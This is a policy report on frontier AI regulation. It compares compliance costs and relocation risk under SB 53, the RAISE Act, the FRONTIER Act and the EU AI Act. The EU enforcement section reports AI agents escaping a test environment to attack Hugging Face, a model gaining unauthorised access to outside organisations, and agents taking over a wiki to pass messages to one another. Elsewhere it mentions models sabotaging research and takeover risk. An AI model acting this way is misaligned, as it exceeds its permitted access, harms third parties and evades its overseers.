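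SB 53, California's law on frontier AI transparency, appears to have no published compliance cost estimate of its own. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers that already publish the required details in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, meet the law's duty to publish a report. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an expert estimate that such a training run costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. Even Rinehart's highest figure would add about 1 percent to that.

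Some estimates give much higher percentages. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. A cost of €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project, but only 0.04 percent of a €1 billion one. Compliance can therefore be a real burden for a start-up without giving a frontier developer any reason to move. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also notes that companies can avoid a rule without moving, by following its letter while defeating its purpose.

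### The cost in months

Delay costs far more than paperwork. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay would reduce the value of an American data center by $543 million, which is about $1.5 million a day. One day's delay at one modest site therefore costs roughly as much as The Future Society's total cost estimate for its largest model. Delaying an AI model wastes less because the developer's chips stay in use, but the developer may lose customers to competitors that are only a few months behind.

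*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the American research group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. A rule that delays each new model by three months could use up much of that lead, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan need not cause any delay.

### What triggers the duty

A legislator can apply a rule to training a model in the country, to selling it there, or to the company itself. A developer can avoid a limit that covers only domestic training by training abroad, provided it can find enough chips there.

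A duty triggered by sale is much harder to escape. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that American companies that want to sell in the EU must meet its requirements whatever Washington decides. But such a duty does not cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer can use its best model for its own research long before any customer sees it, and in that time a spy could steal the model or the model could sabotage the research. Parekh reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. During such a pause, a rule triggered by release does not apply to the unreleased models, even if hundreds of employees use them every day.

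*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching the duty to the company. In its example, a law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then address all of the company's risky activities, including how it uses models internally and guards its research secrets. Ball later joined the White House science office, so the idea does not come only from people who favour heavy regulation.

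Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object to laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when given more computing power to think about a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise advises against using training compute as the only threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't want the law to apply only once a model shows dangerous abilities, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them.

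A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that a spending threshold would miss companies behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to many of them, and they admit they have no very good answer to it.

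A rule that applies to certain companies prevents leakage only if it still applies after a company moves its headquarters. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above its threshold, with extra duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That definition doesn't depend on where the training took place. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would cover any developer of such a model if the developer operates in American interstate or foreign commerce. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes heavier duties for companies that, counting their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and still heavier ones at $10 billion. An American developer could not escape the bill's duties by training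 in Abu Dhabi or opening a subsidiary there.

### The rules one by one

Disclosure and incident-reporting duties are unlikely to push development abroad, because they cost little and a company would gain almost nothing by moving. Stricter deadlines hardly change this. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Moving its researchers would cost a company far more than either fine.

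Outside audits are more intrusive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as independent checks of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims, based on deep access to non-public information. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits in another federal bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But audits need not cause much delay. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over releases. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits, which suggests that the company doesn't see them as a reason to move development abroad.

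Embedded evaluators see even more. Anthropic has voluntarily let them in and stayed at the frontier, so the burden is evidently manageable. They would slow a company down only if someone could stop its work based on their reports.

Requiring a license before release delays deployment. One federal bill would ban a company from deploying an advanced model unless it takes part in government testing and hands over its code, training data and model weights on request. The ban would cover open-source releases, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that wants American customers would gain nothing by moving abroad, but foreign rivals could win customers elsewhere while it waits. The ban would not cover a developer's internal use of its models.

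Limits on training compute restrict development directly, and if they cover only domestic data centers, companies have a strong incentive to train abroad. AI Futures Project suggests a less burdensome version, in which companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Complying would cost companies less because they could keep earning money from customers. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares wherever the chips were located.

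A speed limit on automated research has to apply to the company itself, because the research is internal. Amodei would have companies wait 60 to 90 days, while AI Futures Project suggests letting them use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the nine-month rule, an American lead of four to eight months would mean that Chinese researchers could be working with equally capable models one to five months before the Americans, unless China also slowed down. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies adopt speed limits with an exception if a demonstrably less cautious competitor would otherwise pull ahead. A government could write the same exception into law, which would limit the growth of foreign rivals but give companies a constant reason to argue that the exception applied.

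A data-center moratorium is the easiest rule to escape, because a company can avoid it by building abroad. It also doesn't limit what companies can train on existing chips.

The ratings below are judgements based on the test, because nobody has measured leakage from any of these rules.

| Rule | Cost to a frontier developer | Usual trigger | Likely leakage | Risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | About $1 million a year or less; no delay | Company or sale | Very low | Little directly |
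| Incident reporting | Some staff time; no delay | Company | Very low | Little directly, but others can learn from failures |
| Outside audits | Fees and exposure of secrets; little delay | Company | Low | Some, if the company must fix what auditors find |
| Embedded evaluators | Exposure of secrets; little delay | Company | Low | Some, and more if a regulator can act on their reports |
| Licensing before release | Weeks or months per model | Sale | Low to moderate, through foreign rivals | Much of the risk from misuse, little from internal use |
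| Limit on training compute | Months or years | Place of training, or company | High if it covers only domestic training; otherwise moderate, through foreign rivals | Much, while the country's developers lead |
| Speed limit on automated research | Two to nine months per generation of models | Company | Moderate, through foreign rivals | Much of the risk from self-improving AI |
| Data-center moratorium | A year or more per site | Place of construction | High, through diverted investment | Little |

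### Do the safest rules to adopt alone achieve anything?

In the table, the rules that push the least development abroad also do the least to reduce risk directly, apart from the data-center moratorium. Governments also have political reasons to prefer these rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

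California's SB 53, for example, left out several requirements of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, including yearly outside audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that developers have to disclose what they intend to do, but not to demonstrate that it works. Complying with SB 53 costs little for a company that already publishes a safety plan, partly because it has so little to change. The same may be true of parts of the EU code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists, for each safety measure in a draft of the code, the relevant steps that leading companies had already promised or taken.

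Heavier rules could achieve much more. AI Futures Project gives an example, with figures invented for illustration, in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government enforced a limit on it, the chance might fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Publishing safety plans could hardly reduce the risk that much.

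Supporters of disclosure can reply that nobody could run such a system without the information that lighter rules provide. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. The AI Futures Project wants the government to set up ways to check companies' claims before it needs to enforce a limit, so that it can act at short notice.

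The FRONTIER Act shows how a law could combine disclosure duties with capability limits. Developers would have to publish safety plans and follow them. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body with access to unredacted records. If that body found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend work on the model or its use, even inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days. A company that never received an order would bear little more than the cost of the audits and reports, so the rule should push much less development abroad than a standing limit on computing power. The bill is not law, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

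The reply is therefore convincing only if a government eventually uses the information. If it collects reports for years but never gains the power to act on them, disclosure is useful only if having to report improves developers' conduct.

Researchers could look for that effect in California by comparing developers above and below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after the law took effect in January 2026. They could check whether the larger ones began to test models for longer, hire more safety staff or postpone more releases. The comparison would be rough because few companies are involved and events such as the summer's AI breakout affected all of them. Researchers could run another test in New York, where a 72-hour deadline begins in January 2027. If developers then find and fix faults sooner, the duty has changed their safety work as well as their paperwork.

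The best evidence would come from inside the companies, where auditors or embedded evaluators could check whether a developer changed a model or delayed its release to avoid publishing an embarrassing result. If companies instead write vaguer safety plans or run fewer of the tests they would have to report, disclosure has made them less careful.

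## Relocation threats and federal preemption in the United States

American states have already tried acting alone. California regulates frontier developers while most states don't, and a company can move from San Francisco to Texas without an export licence or a visa. If safety rules drive AI developers away, they would probably move to other states before moving abroad.

### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

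California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of the model causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill was therefore a capability limit, though developers would have applied it to themselves. No official would have had to approve a release, but the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rule.

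A developer whose violation caused serious harm could also have been fined up to 10 percent of what it spent on computing to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he did not say that OpenAI would leave. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered companies that did business in the state, wherever they had their headquarters. Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

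Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered large, expensive models even when they did harmless work, but ignored smaller models in risky uses. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so fear of losing them may have influenced him. Because he vetoed the bill, nobody knows whether it would have driven any companies out of the state.

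### The lighter laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to try again with SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and justify any material change within 30 days. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires them to report to the state's emergency office, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law therefore covers some risks that a rule triggered by release would miss. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

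New York similarly softened its RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and she approved the final version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the result closely tracks California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* does add its own requirements that large developers disclose their owners to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running it.

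In July 2026, Illinois followed and became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
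|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
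| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computing, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

No frontier developer appears to have left California over SB 1047 or SB 53. Companies responded to these laws with compliance measures and political activity. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before it took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at Andreessen Horowitz funded a political action committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly.

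### Who threatened to leave, and who left

Technology companies have talked about relocating for many reasons, and press accounts often conflate them. Only two of the four best-known cases concerned AI safety rules.

| Company and date | Dispute | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | EU AI Act | Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't | Altman said two days later that OpenAI had no plans to leave; it opened an office in Dublin |
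| X and SpaceX, July 2024 | A California law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity | Elon Musk said he would move both headquarters to Texas | Both moved |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Kwon warned that talent would leave California | Newsom vetoed the bill; OpenAI stayed |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | California's review of its plan to become a more conventional company | Executives reportedly discussed leaving the state; OpenAI denied having plans to go | The attorney general let the plan proceed, and OpenAI promised to stay |

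Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from a market, which is different from relocation. OpenAI would have lost its European customers and kept its researchers in San Francisco. He also spoke before the EU had settled the text of the law, when the threat could still influence it.

Musk is the only one who moved, and a month later he endorsed SB 1047. Moving a headquarters also doesn't necessarily move jobs out of state. When X closed its San Francisco office, it sent the staff there to San Jose and Palo Alto, both in California.

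These outcomes don't show that the threats were empty. A company that threatens to leave and then gets what it wants has no reason to go, so the 2024 case is equally consistent with a bluff and with a serious warning. SB 53 is a better test because it became law, but complying costs developers very little, and moving wouldn't exempt them.

### Why a state's law can follow a company that leaves

A state, like a country, can impose duties on developers whose models are sold or used within its borders. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in New York, so a developer that moved its researchers from Manhattan to Miami would still have to file reports with New York as long as it served customers in the state.

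The US Constitution limits what a state can require of AI developers. A court must find some real connection between the company and the state, though regular sales there usually suffice. The First Amendment also restricts what a state can make companies publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of speech. Safety plans are closer to ordinary product information than those reports are, but a developer could bring a similar challenge to a law that required it to publish one.

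Most of the argument concerns the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from it a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies, even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

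Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that this ruling doesn't protect state rules on AI development. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025), he told a House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to satisfy one state differs from a model trained to satisfy another. A farmer can keep some pigs differently for California, but a developer cannot afford 50 training runs, each lasting months, so when one state changes how a model is trained, the model changes for everyone.

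Frazier's distinction would matter for a law like SB 1047, which could have kept a model from release until its maker altered it. It matters less for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a developer can publish a plan and report incidents without changing the model. New York's law may be a little safer in court than California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's law has a clause limiting it to models with a link to the state, which could help against a Commerce Clause challenge, and that California's law has no such clause.

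### The fight over preemption

Companies that dislike a state law can ask the federal government to override it, which is called preemption. They have no higher government to ask when the law is national. Federal policymakers have considered preempting state AI laws since 2025. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders failed to get a similar measure into the annual defense bill.

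President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. In the order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous.

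An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to override one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* identifies Colorado as the test case in the courts. But Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it might settle little about frontier safety laws.

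In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that many state laws don't neatly separate development from use. For example, a company might be able to comply with a state law on how chatbots treat children only by training its model differently.

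Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covered fewer subjects than the draft's: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which the Office of Rep. Trahan names as the clause's targets. In return, the act would give the federal government the emergency powers described earlier, which none of the three states has, and make them the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop a president from using export controls for this purpose, as the administration seems to have done in June.

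In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the revision but still objected to preemption. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing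 about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

Any of these bills that has not passed by January 2027, when control of Congress changes after November's elections, will lapse. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

### One national rule or many experiments

Frazier favors a single rule partly because of the expense of 50 training runs, but he also argues that AI affects national security, for example by making it easier to create bioweapons. He says the Constitution gives such matters to the federal government even when Congress has not acted. Another objection is that California's rules would shape the models Texans use, even though Texans cannot vote for California's legislators. He proposes that Congress govern how companies develop frontier models and that the states govern how people use them.

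This argument is stronger for heavier rules. If California capped training, its voters would slow AI development for the whole country. But the laws that states have passed don't conflict in the way Frazier feared. A developer can comply with all three by writing one safety plan and meeting the shortest reporting deadline. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework".

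Supporters of state laws reply that Congress might never act, or might pass a weak law. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, even though states have held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled.

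The federal bills are good evidence for Carson's side. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked the state laws on safety plans, transparency reports and incidents. Congress had something to copy because a few states went first, as some did with aerosol sprays in the 1970s. But copying also moved the rules towards the mildest version, since New York weakened its law to match California's. The state laws have produced few results so far, because California's is less than a year old and the other two have not taken effect. If Congress overrides them now, nobody will find out whether 72-hour reporting or yearly audits make developers safer.

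A federal minimum that states can exceed would keep most of the benefits of both. Developers would have one basic set of duties, and states could still try stricter rules. New York's law already makes some room for this by letting its regulator accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict. California's SB 53 applies Frazier's logic within the state by barring cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

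### From states to countries

Leaving a country is much harder than leaving a state, so the absence of an exodus from California is useful evidence about countries too. A company that won't move from San Francisco to Austin to avoid a disclosure duty is very unlikely to move to Abu Dhabi instead. This supports the view that the United States, or another large market, can adopt such rules alone without losing its developers.

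This evidence does not cover capability limits, since no state has one in force. It is also weaker for small countries, because developers have strong reasons to stay and keep selling in California, which is one of the world's largest economies and has an unusual concentration of AI researchers.

The spread of the state laws is a poor guide to whether China would follow an American rule. New York and Illinois share a language, a legal system and many companies with California, and they gain no military advantage by refusing to copy its law. Congress can also impose a common rule on states that won't cooperate, but no institution can do that to the United States and China. No higher government can preempt a national law, so a developer that objects to one can only lobby its own government, comply or try to leave. National governments may therefore hear more threats of relocation than California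 did.

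## Do EU rules become global practice for frontier AI?

The EU has few frontier AI developers, so its rules mainly set conditions for selling to Europeans, and companies may find it easier to meet those conditions everywhere. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies follow the rules outside the EU and de jure when other governments copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had both effects. If the AI Act did the same for frontier models, the EU could make them safer worldwide by acting alone.

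### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argued that a jurisdiction's rules spread through companies when five conditions hold.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to give up | Mostly. The EU has about 450 million people, and OpenAI dropped its 2023 threat to leave within two days |
| The regulator has the capacity to write and enforce rules | Partly. The staff is small for the task |
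| The standards are stricter than elsewhere | Partly. The EU can order a model off the market, which no American state can do, but New York will have shorter deadlines for reporting some incidents |
| The targets of the rules cannot easily move | Yes for sales, because European customers stay where they are. No for training, most of which takes place elsewhere |
| Splitting the product by region is not worthwhile | Yes for the trained model. No for filters, features and paperwork |

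The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more.

Siegmann and Anderljung recast the condition about splitting as a comparison of costs, in which a company weighs the expense of keeping two versions against what it would lose by selling the European version everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an EU rule required a change in training that would reduce sales outside Europe by $100 million. If training a second model without the change would cost $1 billion, the company would sell the European version worldwide. If the rule instead required a filter on the model's answers, the company could switch the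 filter off outside Europe for perhaps $1 million, and probably would.

An EU rule is more likely to spread beyond the EU if it affects an early stage of development. When a developer removes a dangerous ability from a model, users outside the EU get the safer model too. A report to the EU's AI Office affects those users only if writing it leads the developer to fix something.

### The forecast of 2022

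While the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for products that the draft classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

The draft AI Act had no special rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act might affect these models anyway, because their developers would want customers' products to comply. They also recognized that legislators might add duties for foundation models, and legislators later did. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, and suggested that Californian rules might shape US federal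 law.

Their main prediction remains untested, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Their suggestion about California has held up better, since the federal bills of 2026 closely follow its law. They also thought the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter legislation than the EU. It still has not, but in June 2026 the US government took two frontier models out of public use, which the EU has not yet done. Anderljung has since joined the panel of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

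### What the largest models must meet

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

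A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. It may argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. Otherwise it must:

- test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
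- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless their models carry systemic risk. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, cybersecurity breaches within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. They must also decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work,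 and who provides assurance that the system functions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that companies must describe this division in their safety frameworks.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused because it thought the code would hold back innovation and that Europe's whole approach to AI was mistaken. The large Chinese developers are not on the list either. A company that refuses is still subject to the AI Act if it sells in the EU, but it has to show compliance another way.

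### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and order a model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The Commission prefers informal talks and holds its formal powers in reserve, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

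The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions concerned copyright, but some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that doesn't answer can receive a second request and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

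The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

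Another case exposed a weakness in incident reporting. OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't disclose when. It was unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody had shown measurable harm.

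As far as is publicly known, the Commission had only asked questions by late November. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use all their powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report about themselves.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not weaken these powers. It postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans, which took effect on 2 December, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose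 models kept their original timetable.

### Have companies changed what they do elsewhere?

Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. This shows that the company takes the code seriously enough to explain itself, but not that the code changed its conduct. Stelling and colleagues found that parts of the code matched existing practice. Where the code copied what companies already did, later similarity between the code and their conduct is not evidence of a Brussels effect.

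Anthropic's behaviour suggests that EU rules have a limited effect on global practice. Although it signed the EU's code of practice in full, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause and wrote a separate compliance framework for California. A company that can write separate documents for each jurisdiction does not have to apply the EU's documentation requirements worldwide.

Compliance has been uneven even within the EU. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which readers anywhere could use, but Euractiv found that many had published only sketchy information or none at all.

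Developers mostly sell the same trained models in Europe and America, as expected given the cost of training. But they would also do this if the Act required no change to the models, so it doesn't establish a Brussels effect. Evidence of one would be a developer changing a model to satisfy the EU and then selling the changed version elsewhere. No such case is publicly known for a frontier model.

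In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, notes that the EU AI Act's open-source exemption rewards this split, so the release might be an example of EU rules shaping global practice. But Meta also had commercial and security reasons to keep its best model closed, and no public evidence shows that the exemption was the deciding factor.

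### Products withheld from the EU

A company can also respond to European rules by launching late in Europe or not at all. The rules then protect Europeans from the product but also deprive them of its benefits, and they leave the product unchanged for everyone else. There are several examples, most involving other laws.

| Product | What happened | Law or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
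| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From September 2024, the licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment |

Bard and Apple Intelligence did eventually launch in the EU, which suggests that the European market was worth the effort. The Llama licence is a clearer case of splitting a product by region. Meta only had to add a clause, not train a second model. The clause kept European developers from building on the model but did not make it any safer.

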